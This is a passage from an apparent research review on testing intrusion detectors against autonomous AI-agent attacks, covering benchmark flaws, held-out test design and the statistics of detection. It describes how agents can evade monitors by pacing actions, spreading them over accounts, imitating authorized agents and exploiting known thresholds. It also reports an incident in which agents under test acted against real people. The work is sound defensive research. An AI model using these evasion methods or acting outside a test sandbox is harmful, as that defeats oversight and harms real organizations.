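The datasets contain 20 and 44 malicious nodes. MAGIC detected nearly all of them, but raised so many false alerts that the true ones were hard to find, while three detectors flagged nothing. Only ORTHRUS on ProvAttack2 produced a list short enough for an analyst to read.

These results are weak evidence of the detectors' general ability, because each attack ran once, over a short period, and nobody tuned the detectors to the data. Cai and colleagues also don't explain why FLASH flagged about ten times as many harmless nodes in the first dataset as in the second, even though both use the same harmless activity. Random variation between training runs is one possibility.

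They also propose measuring technique coverage, the share of attack techniques on which a detector reaches a chosen precision or recall. This would be useful for evaluating detectors of agent intrusions, because a detector's high overall recall may come from detecting one common technique that an agent can replace. They have not yet reported results for this measure.

### Is there public telemetry from agents' attacks?

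No public dataset appears to contain a victim's telemetry from an intrusion that a language-model agent carried out. Hugging Face's published timeline describes what the agents did, but a detector needs the underlying logs, including the harmless activity around each action.

Newer benchmarks mostly reuse older attacks. For example, Sun and colleagues built HIDBench from engagements 3 and 5 and the NodLink dataset, whose attacks predate capable agents. Cybench and CyberGym use agents as attackers, but they measure whether an agent can solve hacking tasks, not whether a defender could detect it. In ProvAttack, the agent produced only harmless activity.

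Another option is to have a model write the logs. Microsoft's *Accelerating detection engineering using AI assisted synthetic attack logs generation* (2026) proposes this because good attack logs are hard to collect. These logs can help check whether a rule uses the right fields and matches the event it describes. They are poor evidence of how agents behave, because they contain a model's predictions of the traces an attack would leave and may omit the failed commands and changes of plan in a real intrusion.

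### The same alerts by window and by node

Even with good data, the unit of counting can greatly change a score. Suppose a detector watches one machine for a day, divided into 96 windows of 15 minutes. An intrusion involves 20 malicious nodes spread over four windows. The detector flags 60 nodes, and any window with a flagged node counts as flagged. For simplicity, each node appears in only one window.

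| Flagged window | Malicious nodes in the window | Malicious nodes flagged | Harmless nodes flagged | Verdict on the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 3 | 1 | 11 | Correct |
| 02:15 | 5 | 0 | 14 | Correct |
| 05:00 | 8 | 1 | 9 | Correct |
| 05:15 | 4 | 0 | 16 | Correct |
| 13:30 | 0 | 0 | 8 | False |
| Total | 20 | 2 | 58 | 4 of 5 correct |

The detector has 100% recall and 80% precision when scored by window, but only 10% recall and 3.3% precision when scored by node. At 02:15 and 05:15 it flagged only harmless nodes, but those windows count as correct because an intrusion was under way. An analyst who opened the 02:15 alert would find 14 harmless programs and files and might reasonably close it.

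Giving a detector credit for alerts near a malicious node can distort its score even more. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) re-examined 994 alerts that ThreaTrace raised on the 2018 CADETS data. Only seven of the flagged nodes were malicious according to ThreaTrace's own labels, a precision of 0.7%. But ThreaTrace's scoring method counts a malicious node as detected if any alert falls within two hops of it, and ignores false alerts within two hops of a malicious node. This turned seven correct alerts into 12,847 detections and removed 144 false alerts, so the reported precision was 93.8%.

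A fair comparison of detectors needs the same scoring rule as well as the same labels. When Moon and colleagues switched to the stricter ORTHRUS labels, precision rose slightly to 0.9% if they counted only the flagged nodes, but fell from 93.8% to 3.7% if they gave credit for neighbors.

On OpTC, the choice of labels affected the results more than the errors in the logs did. Majorczyk and colleagues tested Flash on one machine with its original labels and found a precision of 14% and a recall of 85%. With their own labels, precision was 99% and recall was 25%. Correcting the logs barely changed either figure.

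### When information from the test leaks into the detector

A detector can also score well because its builders used information that a defender wouldn't have. Moon and colleagues found that the released code for ORTHRUS and Velox chose the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that scored best on the test attacks. ThreaTrace and MAGIC also used test labels to select models or thresholds.

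To measure the effect, Moon and colleagues trained each of four configurations 40 times and compared the checkpoint that scored best on the test with the last one saved. The table gives the average attack detection precision, the ranking measure from the eight-system comparison. Its maximum is 1.

| Detector and data | Checkpoint chosen on the test | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| ORTHRUS, CADETS 2018 | 0.526 | 0.280 |
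| Velox, CADETS 2018 | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| ORTHRUS, THEIA 2018 | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Velox, THEIA 2018 | 0.755 | 0.423 |

The scores fell by about half, but the better detector on each dataset stayed the same. A published ranking may therefore still hold even when this kind of leakage makes the scores far too high.

Training on later data is another form of leakage. MAGIC's training data included events from after the test period, and its code removed training events that involved nodes labeled as malicious. A defender couldn't do either, because later events and the identities of malicious nodes are unknown at training time. Shuffling log sequences before splitting them into training and test sets causes a similar problem. Guerra and colleagues avoid it by reserving the last days of each dataset for testing and choosing thresholds only from earlier harmless activity.

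A threshold chosen this way can still give a misleading false alarm rate. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among N harmless nodes, as in ORTHRUS. If later harmless activity has the same distribution of scores, each new harmless node has a 1/(N + 1) probability of exceeding the threshold. With 100,000 calibration nodes, 300,000 new harmless nodes would produce about three false alerts. With 1,000 calibration nodes, they would produce about 300. Moon and colleagues saw this effect when they used smaller samples to calibrate one CADETS model. The median number of false positives rose from 2 to as many as 464, although the model and its test scores stayed the same.

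### Few attacks and easy attacks

Many evaluations include only a few attacks. If a detector finds three out of three, its true recall on similar attacks could still be only 37%, because a detector with that recall would find all three about 5% of the time (0.37³). Finding ten out of ten would raise this lower limit to 74%.

These limits apply only if the attacks are independent, but attacks by one team usually share tools and habits. In OpTC, one company carried out the attacks and coordinated the test. Guerra and colleagues found that the attacks in ATLASv2, a dataset of Windows intrusions, share much of their payload structure. Ten such attacks may provide little more evidence than two or three independent ones.

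The attacks in a dataset may also be too easy to find. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2025) measured how much background activity recurred at predictable intervals and how many attack behaviors already appeared in the harmless training data. Across the DARPA and ATLAS datasets, synthetic background activity made harmless items easier to recognize, and conspicuous attacks made malicious items easier to recognize, which raised the scores of every detector tested.

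Guerra and colleagues built a simple allowlist that flags any process whose program name or path did not occur in the training data. On all four of their engagement 3 datasets, it had a higher F1 at the chosen thresholds than the learned detectors, including ORTHRUS, Velox and MAGIC. On the Trace data, it found 82% of the malicious processes, but only 5.7% of its alerts were correct.

This allowlist would flag nothing if an agent worked entirely through programs already on the machine. If an allowlist does as well as a detector on a dataset, the detector's score there doesn't show whether it would notice such an agent. A builder should therefore run an allowlist before anything more complex.

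Richer data can reveal larger differences between methods. THEIA has values for 87% of its descriptive fields, such as paths and command lines, compared with 24% for CADETS. On THEIA, Guerra and colleagues' graph model had an average precision of 0.55, while no other learned detector exceeded 0.09. At its original threshold, the graph model still had a slightly lower F1 than the allowlist. A lower threshold more than doubled the model's F1, but Guerra and colleagues found it by trying thresholds on the test data.

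### PIDSMaker and common procedures

PIDSMaker, the framework that grew out of the eight-system comparison, removes many of the differences between evaluations. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) describes a version with eight detectors and 13 DARPA datasets. A configuration file describes each detector in seven stages, from building the graph to triage. PIDSMaker can also repeat training, five times by default, to measure variation between runs.

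Shared code can also spread a mistake to every study that uses it. PIDSMaker's option for choosing a checkpoint on the test data affects all its detectors. Moon and colleagues also found that PIDSMaker's version of ThreaTrace reverses a rule in the original and flags nodes that the model classifies correctly and confidently. In all 15 of their runs on engagement 3 data, it flagged every node it scored. Cai and colleagues also used PIDSMaker, so this reversal may explain ThreaTrace's perfect recall and very large number of false alerts on ProvAttack.

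Another fault affects the evidence for simple detectors. Velox was supposed to use only the attributes of two nodes, such as their names. Because of a programming error, the values for some nodes also depended on how many events had reached them, which gave Velox information about the graph. Correcting the error lowered its score on CADETS and had an unclear effect on THEIA. But a corrected version with a different encoding of file paths ranked every CADETS attack above all harmless activity, and the allowlist uses no graph at all. So it still seems likely that unusual names reveal many of the DARPA attacks.

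Bilot and colleagues point out that the datasets rarely label harmless anomalies, such as software updates and unusual maintenance. PIDSMaker can count false alerts, but without such labels it can't show whether they came from events a defender could learn to recognize.

### A checklist for evaluating a detector

1. Count the attacks it detects within a fixed alert budget. One trained copy of ORTHRUS had an attack detection precision of 0.50, but an analyst working down its ranking would have reached the last attack only at position 6,754. The test should also process alerts in time order. When Moon and colleagues did this on the 2019 THEIA data with a limit of ten alerts, earlier alerts filled the queue and both true ones were lost.

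2. Measure the time from the intruder's first action to the first true alert. Include the time needed to collect and process the logs. The agents at Hugging Face gained wide access overnight, so a detector that reports once a day could be too late.

3. Train it several times and report the spread. Guerra and colleagues measured ORTHRUS's precision on CADETS as 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.55 over five runs. Perfect precision in three runs and zero in two would produce exactly these figures, so the average alone would hide a serious risk.

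4. Count false alerts per machine per day. A team that can examine 54 alerts a day across 2,000 machines can afford 0.027 per machine. Ten harmless days on one machine without a false alert can't establish such a low rate, because a detector that averaged 0.3 a day would pass that test 5% of the time and raise 600 a day across the network. A week on 200 machines gives 1,400 machine-days. At the affordable rate, that would produce about 38 false alerts, enough for a rough estimate.

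## Testing a detector on agents that improvise their path

A detector can pass all of these checks on public data and still miss an AI agent, because the public data contain no intrusions by agents. To test the detector on new routes, a tester has to generate them by running agents in several networks. The tester must withhold some of those runs from the people who build and tune the detector, and which runs to withhold depends on what is supposed to be new to the detector.

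### New networks, new agents and intruders that react

Normal activity differs between networks. Suppose a company builds a detector at its headquarters and installs it at a subsidiary, where administrators use other tools and backups run at noon. Even if an intruder behaves exactly as before, an anomaly detector's baseline now describes the wrong network. It raises alerts about the noon backup, and it may accept a remote login that was routine at headquarters but that nobody at the subsidiary makes. A rule that flags a web server starting a command shell is less affected, unless the subsidiary runs an old application that does this all day. An attack graph of the headquarters is useless at the subsidiary, but the defender can scan the new network and replace the graph much sooner than they can collect a new baseline.

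An agent with a new model, harness or objective changes the attack but not the network's normal activity. This mainly weakens misuse detection, because rules may not cover the steps a new objective requires, and a classifier trained on recorded attacks may have learned patterns specific to one harness. An anomaly detector models normal activity instead of attacks, so a new agent is harder for it to detect only if that agent behaves more like the network's normal users than earlier agents did.

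An intruder that knows about the detector can weaken every family of detection methods by looking for whatever the detector ignores. It can also adapt to each fix, whereas a detector moved to a new network mainly needs a new baseline. Even an agent unaware of the detector may adapt slightly, because a blocked connection produces an error and agents respond to errors by trying something else.

Evaluations rarely include intruders that adapt to the detector. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines eleven works on a related problem, detecting agents that an attacker has taken over. Only one of those works tested adaptive attackers.

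### Will agents defeat behavioral detection?

In their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to weaken behavioral detection as well as signature-based detection. Defenders have caught human intruders who use only the tools already in a network by profiling their consistent habits. An intruder that varies its behavior repeats each action less often, so any single action is less likely to cross an alert threshold. Agents could sustain this variation at scale, and any habits they have may change with each update to the model, the harness or the tools. They could also hide among the authorized agents that companies use for IT administration, which work with the same tools and interfaces.

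An intruder that varies its behavior defeats a detector based on a profile of the attacker. An anomaly detector, however, needs only normal activity to repeat, and an intruder that varies freely is likely to do something unusual sooner or later. Resembling authorized agents makes the intruder harder for an anomaly detector to catch, but it also limits how much the intruder can vary. An intruder can vary freely and still resemble authorized agents only where normal activity is very diverse. Networks with many authorized agents may become that diverse, and the argument is most convincing there.

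The main reply is that an agent must take certain steps to reach its goal whichever route it chooses, and a defender can watch for those steps. Agents also fail often, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues themselves point out that each new attempt gives the defender another chance. They cite modeling in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an intruder's success.

An agent that has to retry gives the defender more chances to notice it. Suppose an agent must get through five stages, each attempt has a 25% chance of success, and the defender notices 5% of attempts. The agent then completes all five stages unnoticed about 38% of the time, or 16% if the defender notices 10% of attempts. For an agent that always succeeded at the first attempt, the figures would be 77% and 59%. The calculation assumes that the defender notices each attempt independently, which overstates the defender's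 chances if the agent keeps repeating an action that no sensor records.

Google's analysts add that the attack tools they have examined trade stealth for speed. Fabian (2026), who heads Google's red teams, expects in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security* that groups with carefully chosen targets will hesitate to use such tools, because an unpredictable agent makes noise and may lose them access that was hard to gain. Ransomware groups care more about volume and can tolerate some clumsiness. The analysts' observation therefore applies best to criminals who attack many targets at once, and it may stop applying to other groups as agents become more reliable.

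Noisy agents can still be hard to stop. Fabian warns that they often reach their goal before an analyst has read the alert. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, a member of Google's threat intelligence team predicts that criminals will prefer attacks that are too fast for defenders to respond to. A test should therefore record when each alert arrives and count it as a success only if it arrives before the agent reaches its goal.

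### Provenance detectors on industrial machines

The best evidence on new environments comes from Xiao and colleagues, who evaluated five provenance detectors on data from two commercial security services. One service protects about 5,000 Windows users and the other about 10,000 Linux users. The researchers left each detector's settings and default threshold unchanged and averaged the results of ten runs.

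Normal activity was more predictable in DARPA's 2018 data than on a real machine. In the DARPA data, more than 96% of processes had less than 20% unfamiliar records, meaning records unlike the earlier ones. On the real machine, only about 65% of processes were this predictable, and for about 20% every record was unfamiliar.

The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first three columns use the same staged attack on a Windows test machine, but each uses training data from a different source. The last two columns use real attacks.

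| Detector | Trained on the same machine | Trained on a real user's machine | Trained on Linux | Real mining attack | Real data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORTHRUS | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| KAIROS | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Flash | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| NodLink | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MAGIC | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

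The average fell by 27 percentage points when the training data came from another Windows machine and by 38 when they came from Linux. The first drop may be due to the change of machine or to the richer normal activity in the new training data. The test machine's own training data covered little more than system startup, while the other Windows machine had a real user who also browsed and downloaded files, as the attacker did. Such activity can make an attack harder to distinguish even on the same machine. When Xiao and colleagues instead trained on Windows and tested on Linux, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.64, probably because the Windows data were more varied.

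The mining attack had compromised more than 2,000 cloud machines to generate cryptocurrency. NodLink detected 86% of the malicious processes because their encoded command lines were unusual, but it also raised almost 40,000 false alerts. An agent that wrote ordinary commands would not stand out in this way. ORTHRUS flagged an average of nine malicious and nine harmless items, which might be enough to start an investigation. In a separate count from the same study, it flagged no malicious items and six harmless ones, so its success may depend on the training run.

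In the data theft, the intruder was present before monitoring began, so the training data included malicious activity. NodLink still found 95% of the malicious processes, because they remained rare compared with normal ones. Replacing the contaminated local training data with clean data from the separate test machine lowered its AUROC from 0.94 to 0.55.

Xiao and colleagues also measured false alarms on a machine where new processes appeared every day. Three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items, KAIROS less than 12% and ORTHRUS less than 1%. The detectors had been trained on a single day, and a longer baseline would probably reduce false alarms. About half of the false alarms from MAGIC and Flash came from activity that was in the training data but rare. Grouping similar processes and dismissing the frequent ones cut NodLink's false positive rate from about 25% to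 10%. This left analysts with a third as many items to examine, but it could also dismiss an intruder that repeats one action many times.

These results are strong evidence that anomaly detectors perform worse in a new or changing environment. Both real attacks used conventional malware, so the results provide no evidence about new agents.

### How much do agents' routes vary?

*Incalmo* (2025) introduced MHBench, a benchmark of 40 networks for testing attacks that cross several machines. Leading models could rarely complete such attacks alone. They succeeded in most networks when Incalmo's harness let them plan in high-level tasks and passed the details to specialized components. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes, and the choice of model mattered less than the harness. Two models on this harness might leave similar traces, because the same components issue the commands. A test that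 varies only the model could therefore contain much less variety than it appears to.

Newer models need less help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on ranges, which are practice networks built for attack exercises. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. Because the same agent can get different results in the same network, one run per network is not enough to test a detector. These networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with access to them. A range with a planned series of steps may also offer fewer routes than a real company's network.

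*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) shows how an attacker's route can change when something blocks it. The attacking agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, took all six targets in a small MHBench network. When a defending agent protected one of the two web servers, the attacker broke into the other through an identical flaw and took four targets. Because the technique stayed the same, a rule about it would still have matched, but an alert tied to the protected server would not. In a network of 30 machines, protecting any one of three chosen machines, none of which was a cut in the attack graph, made almost no difference. The attacker took between 18 and 21 targets, compared with 20 when nothing was protected.

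### Tests with defenses switched on

In one of the same study's larger exercises, the monitoring system recorded 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes of the attack. The defending agent took another 16 minutes to block the attacker, which spent the next six hours looking for a way around the block without gaining control of any machines. The attacker had scanned the network and guessed passwords, which are among the easiest activities to detect. Calculating the monitoring system's precision would also require a matching count of alerts from harmless activity.

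The other exercise went worse for the defender. Without a defender, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in about four hours using only default or reused passwords and legitimate administration tools, which supports the argument that an intrusion can resemble normal administration. In the defended run, the defender recorded 6,192 password guesses and blocked their source. But it had left default passwords on its own monitoring system, where the attacker read what the defender was doing and found a new administrator password. The attacker took over six machines in about 12 hours. It was reacting to the defense, and better detector scores would not have prevented that. A second, smaller model defending the same network noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for the first, but lost 11 machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran each of these pairings only once,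 and the defender always had a 30-minute head start.

In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI tested its own defenses by having agents attack a copy of its cloud platform that had the same detection systems as the real one. The agents had an ordinary researcher's access and found a chain of five steps that led to other users' data. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. A more advanced system, which combined cloud scans with sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials. Both behaviors also recurred in the recorded intrusions. AISI gives no detection rate, so the exercise doesn't show how often to expect such alerts.

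No published study appears to have tested sequence models, provenance detectors or attack graphs directly on intrusions by AI agents, so a defender who wants to know how well they work has to test them. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) evaluates agents as a cheaper way to stage attacks and leaves detectability to future work, but it notes that the agents' traces contain many events that standard monitoring tools record.

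### Designing a held-out test

A reasonable test could use four networks, three models, two harnesses and two objectives. Running each of the 48 combinations five times would produce 240 intrusions. In 2025 a successful attack with Incalmo cost at most $15 in model fees, so 240 would cost at most $3,600 at that rate. Longer attacks cost more, and realistic background activity may cost more still.

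The tester then holds out one factor at a time:

1. **Network.** Build and tune the detector on three networks and test it on the fourth, then repeat for each network. Do this once with a baseline from the old networks and once with two weeks of harmless activity from the new one, to separate a detector that can't transfer from one that only needs local data.
2. **Model.** Keep every run by one model out of development, including the runs used to choose settings.
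3. **Harness.** Do the same for each harness, since two models on one harness may behave alike.
4. **Objective.** Develop on agents that steal data, for example, and test on agents that take over computing power.

Each result needs a comparison test whose conditions all appear in the development runs. Both tests should use the same number of development runs, because holding out a network also removes a quarter of the data. All events from one run must stay on the same side of the split. Rule writers should see only the development runs.

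Earlier studies have used parts of this design. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) varied user traffic, attacker strategy and network layout to see how each affected automated defenders. Guerra and colleagues used attacks from before the test period to help choose which version of a model to keep, but not to set its threshold. Their training data also included processes that later turned malicious, because a defender would not have known to remove them.

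*ADR* (2026) describes a detection system for companies' own agents that changes and combines known attacks, runs the results in a sandbox, and measures whether they work and whether they are detected. This is useful for finding gaps, but an agent given only an objective can depart further from known attacks than these variants do. Fabian suggests that security teams begin by automating single stages of their existing exercises. Those runs can test individual rules, but an agent can choose its route only if it controls the whole intrusion.

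The harness should log every command with its time to provide exact labels. The detector should receive only what the defender's sensors recorded. In the main test, the detector should observe without blocking anything, so that the agent doesn't change course in response. A separate set of runs can turn blocking on, and another can tell the agent about the detector. Mixing these with the main results would make it impossible to tell which kind of change caused a failure.

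The test network also has to keep the agents from reaching outside systems. AISI deliberately tests agents with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, and found that agents under test had acted against real people and organizations. A network for testing detectors should have no route to the internet, and its monitoring shouldn't depend on the detector under test.

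### Measuring whether the routes were new

A detector can do well on 240 intrusions because they were nearly identical. To measure how similar the runs are, the tester can write each one as a sequence of techniques and the types of machine involved, merge immediate repeats, and count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Dividing that count by the length of the longer sequence gives a distance from 0 to 1.

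Suppose one run is "list accounts, read credentials, log in to file server, copy database" and another is "list accounts, scan network, read credentials, log in to workstation, copy database". One insertion and one substitution turn the first into the second, so the distance is 2/5, or 0.4. If every command were worded differently, the distance between the raw commands would be 1. A detector based on techniques can ignore the variation that accounts for the difference between 0.4 and 1.

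Comparing the average distance between runs in the same network with the average between runs in different networks shows where the variation comes from. If two runs of one agent average 0.35 apart in the same network and 0.4 apart in different networks, most of the variation comes from the agent's own choices. If the figures are 0.05 and 0.4, the agent does nearly the same thing each time in a given network and the network determines its route, so a test on those runs would reveal much less about improvisation.

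### Harmless agents as background

Companies' own agents should be active during the test. Fabian asks whether defenders can tell the noise of employees' agents from that of attackers' agents, and a test without harmless agents can't show whether they can. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, behavioral rules for recognizing agents had F1 scores of only 0.72 and 0.77, and even rules with a perfect score would flag every authorized agent too.

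The harmless tasks should share steps with intrusions. For example, an agent might list all machines, replace old passwords, or log in to several servers to find out why one failed. Some tasks should contain errors so that harmless agents also retry. The same models and harnesses should be used for both the harmless tasks and the intrusions. Otherwise a classifier could succeed by recognizing the intruder's harness, much as the classifiers in Zavrak's study might have learned the style of the one model behind all the attacks.

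The test also needs a realistic amount of harmless activity. Attacks or anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the samples in the mixed test sets examined in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, while *ADR* describes real traffic from companies' agents as overwhelmingly harmless. The tester can insert one intrusion at a time into ordinary days of activity and set a fixed number of alerts per day. The alert threshold then depends on the harmless activity, and staging more intrusions doesn't make the detector look more precise.

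### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented. Each detector may raise up to ten alerts a day in each network, and each row covers 40 intrusions, ten in each of four networks. An intrusion counts as detected if the detector raises an alert about a malicious action before the agent reaches its objective.

| What is new in the test | Anomaly detector | Technique rules | Classifier trained on attacks |
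|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 28 | 37 |
| Network, with a baseline from other networks | 9 | 26 | 22 |
| Network, with a local baseline | 27 | 26 | 22 |
| Model | 30 | 27 | 33 |
| Harness | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Objective | 26 | 14 | 24 |
| Harmless agents in the background | 16 | 19 | 30 |

The classifier detects only 12 intrusions when the harness is new, so it had mostly learned to recognize the harnesses in its training data. A builder who looked only at the top row would miss this and choose the classifier. Its 30 false alarms on harmless agents are reassuring only if those agents used the same harnesses as the intruders.

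The anomaly detector catches 30 intrusions in its original network, 9 in a new one, and 27 in the new one once it has a local baseline. The difference between 30 and 27 could easily be chance. The detector is a good choice for a defender who can wait two weeks for the baseline and has few authorized agents. A defender with many such agents has to raise the threshold to stay within ten alerts a day, and the detector then misses more than half of the intrusions.

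The technique rules hold up well when the network, model or harness is new. They find only half as many intrusions when the objective is new, which suggests that they cover the steps needed for stealing data but not for taking over computing power. Someone can write the missing rules. With harmless agents in the background, the rules drop from 28 detections to 19, probably because harmless tasks match some of the same rules and use up the ten alerts. Combining the rules with the anomaly detector may help, but we can't tell from the table how much. In a new network with a local baseline, the two detect 27 and 26 intrusions. Together they could detect from 27 to all 40, depending on how many they both miss, and they would have to share the ten alerts. The tester should therefore publish the result of every run.

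Totals can also hide a failure in one network. The anomaly detector's 27 detections could be about seven in each network, or nine in each of three networks and none in the fourth. More runs in the same four networks would not show how well it works in others. Even a detector that worked in all four new networks might work in only about 47% of similar ones, because a detector with that success rate would still work in all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

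## Detecting intruders that slow down or imitate normal activity

A test on new networks, agents and objectives can still leave out changes in pace, which are easy for an intruder to make. Most of the recorded agent intrusions were fast, so a detector tuned on them may depend on bursts of activity. An intruder that spreads the same actions over a month, which is called pacing, produces no burst. We can calculate how pacing affects a detector that counts events.

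### How pacing hides events in the background

Suppose a network produces an average of 100 weakly suspicious events a day, such as failed logins, and an intruder adds 60 more. If the harmless events are independent and the defender knows their average rate, their number over T days varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(100T). In general, k added events over T days, on a background of b events a day, raise the total by this many standard deviations:

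z = k / √(bT)

| Baseline | Days over which the intruder spreads 60 actions | Expected harmless events | Standard deviations above the expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 100 | 6 |
| Whole network | 4 | 400 | 3 |
| Whole network | 16 | 1,600 | 1.5 |
| Whole network | 30 | 3,000 | 1.1 |
| One account with one event a day | 30 | 30 | 11 |

Chance alone is extremely unlikely to produce a count 6 standard deviations above the expected one, but it produces a count more than 1.1 standard deviations above in about one month out of seven.

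Lengthening the window helps until it is longer than the intrusion, after which it only adds noise. A detector that checked the network one day at a time would find two extra events a day, or 0.2 standard deviations, and a 30-day window raises this to 1.1. Counting the same events for one account over the same 30 days raises it to 11, because the background is a hundred times smaller. A narrower baseline can therefore help much more than a longer window.

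Detection over long windows also depends heavily on knowing the normal rate of events. If the defender's estimate of 100 events a day is wrong by 2%, the error over 30 days is 60 events, as many as the intruder added. A quiet account's rate is harder to estimate, but even a 20% error amounts to only six events. The calculation also assumes that events are independent. If harmless events come in groups of four, because a program retries each failed login three times, the standard deviation doubles and the quiet account's count is only 5.5 standard deviations above normal.

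An intruder can make narrow baselines less effective by using more accounts. If it divides the 60 actions among ten such accounts, each account's count is only 1.1 standard deviations above normal. The combined count is 3.5 standard deviations above normal, but the defender has to know which ten accounts to combine.

### Sequential detection with CUSUM

A defender doesn't know when an intrusion will start or how long it will last, so no fixed window fits every case. Sequential detection instead updates a running score after each observation. The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which *Efficient Computer Network Anomaly Detection by Changepoint Detection Methods* (2012) describes as popular in cybersecurity. Its score is:

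Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(q₁(xₜ) / q₀(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the latest observation, q₀ is its probability during normal activity and q₁ is its probability during an intrusion. The detector raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold h. Because the score never falls below zero, a long period of normal activity can't offset later suspicious activity.

Suppose an account normally produces one suspicious event a day and the defender wants to detect a rise to three. If the events occur at random times, a day with x events changes the score by 1.1x − 2, except that the score never falls below zero. Daily counts of 1, 0, 4, 3, 2 and 5 give scores of 0, 0, 2.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 7.4. With a threshold of 7, the detector raises an alert on the sixth day.

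A lower threshold gives earlier alerts but more false ones, as *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) explains. For a fixed change in behavior, this trade is favorable to the defender. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is approximately:

Delay ≈ ln γ / D

γ is the average time between false alarms, and D is the average amount by which the score rises per observation during an intrusion. In the example, D is about 1.3 a day. Allowing one false alarm every 1,000 days gives a delay of about 5 days, and allowing one every 10,000 days gives about 7. The defender gets ten times fewer false alarms for less than two days of extra delay.

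Narrow baselines help here too. If 100 accounts each have one false alarm every 100,000 days, they produce one every 1,000 days between them, and the delay for a compromised account is about 9 days. A single CUSUM on the whole network, where the rate rises only from 100 to 102 events a day, would need about 110 days at the same overall false alarm rate. By then, the 30-day intrusion would be long over. (The simple formula overstates the delay for such small changes, so this figure comes from a more exact approximation.)

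CUSUM also requires a guess about how the intruder will behave. If the intruder adds one event a day instead of two, the score rises by only 0.2 a day on average and detection takes more than six times as long. A builder can run a second CUSUM tuned to smaller changes, but this will cause some extra false alarms.

The favorable tradeoff can disappear if the intruder knows the detector's settings, so defenders have good reason to keep their thresholds secret. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) analyzed an adversary that knows γ and keeps its activity correspondingly close to normal. The detection delay can then grow in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm, so real alerts take about as long to arrive as false ones. But such an adversary achieves less each day, so they also estimated the total damage before detection.

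Intruders can also delay detection by CUSUM by acting intermittently, because the score falls during quiet periods. According to *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018), this works best when the threshold is high because of strict limits on false alarms, but there are countermeasures. A simple countermeasure is to keep a long-term count for each account alongside its CUSUM score, since pauses don't reduce the count.

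### The square-root law of covert communication

Research on hidden radio messages offers an analogy for how much a patient intruder can do. In 2013, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley proved a square-root law for a sender who hides a signal in background noise. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains that the amount of information the sender can hide grows only with the square root of the number of times the sender uses the channel. Four times as many uses only double the hidden information, so the average amount hidden per use falls toward zero as the number of uses grows.

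*Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2019) proves a version closer to intrusion detection. In its model, someone adds packets to a stream of randomly timed network traffic, and an observer who knows the normal rate tries to detect the additions. The number of packets that can stay hidden grows with √(λT), where λ is the normal rate and T is the time. If the number added grows faster than this, the observer can detect the additions with near certainty by counting packets, whatever schedule the sender uses.

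In their proof, the observer's error is the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss, which is 1 for blind guessing. The proof implies that an intruder in the example network can add about eight randomly timed events to a background of 3,000 and keep this total at 0.9 or above. For an account with a background of 30, the limit is less than one event.

How much an intruder can hide also depends on what the defender measures. *Covert Cycle Stealing in a Single FIFO Server* (2020) modeled someone secretly running jobs on another person's server. The number of hidden jobs could grow with the square root of the number of busy periods if the owner knew how many of their own jobs the server completed in each period, but could not grow beyond a constant if the owner knew how long each period lasted. But *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) found a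 square-root law for both measurements when the hidden jobs arrive at random. In that case, the job count was at least as informative as the length, so the best measurement depends on how the intruder behaves.

The law fits intrusions poorly in several ways, some of which favor the defender. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) states the law for a sender who knows a minimum level for the observer's noise. An agent that has just entered a network doesn't know what is normal there, and finding out generates more events. The law also applies equally to all hidden signals, whereas the steps of an intrusion differ. If a web server has never started a command shell, an intruder who starts one has no similar activity to hide it in. Likewise, a radio sender can't hide a signal from an observer who has no noise.

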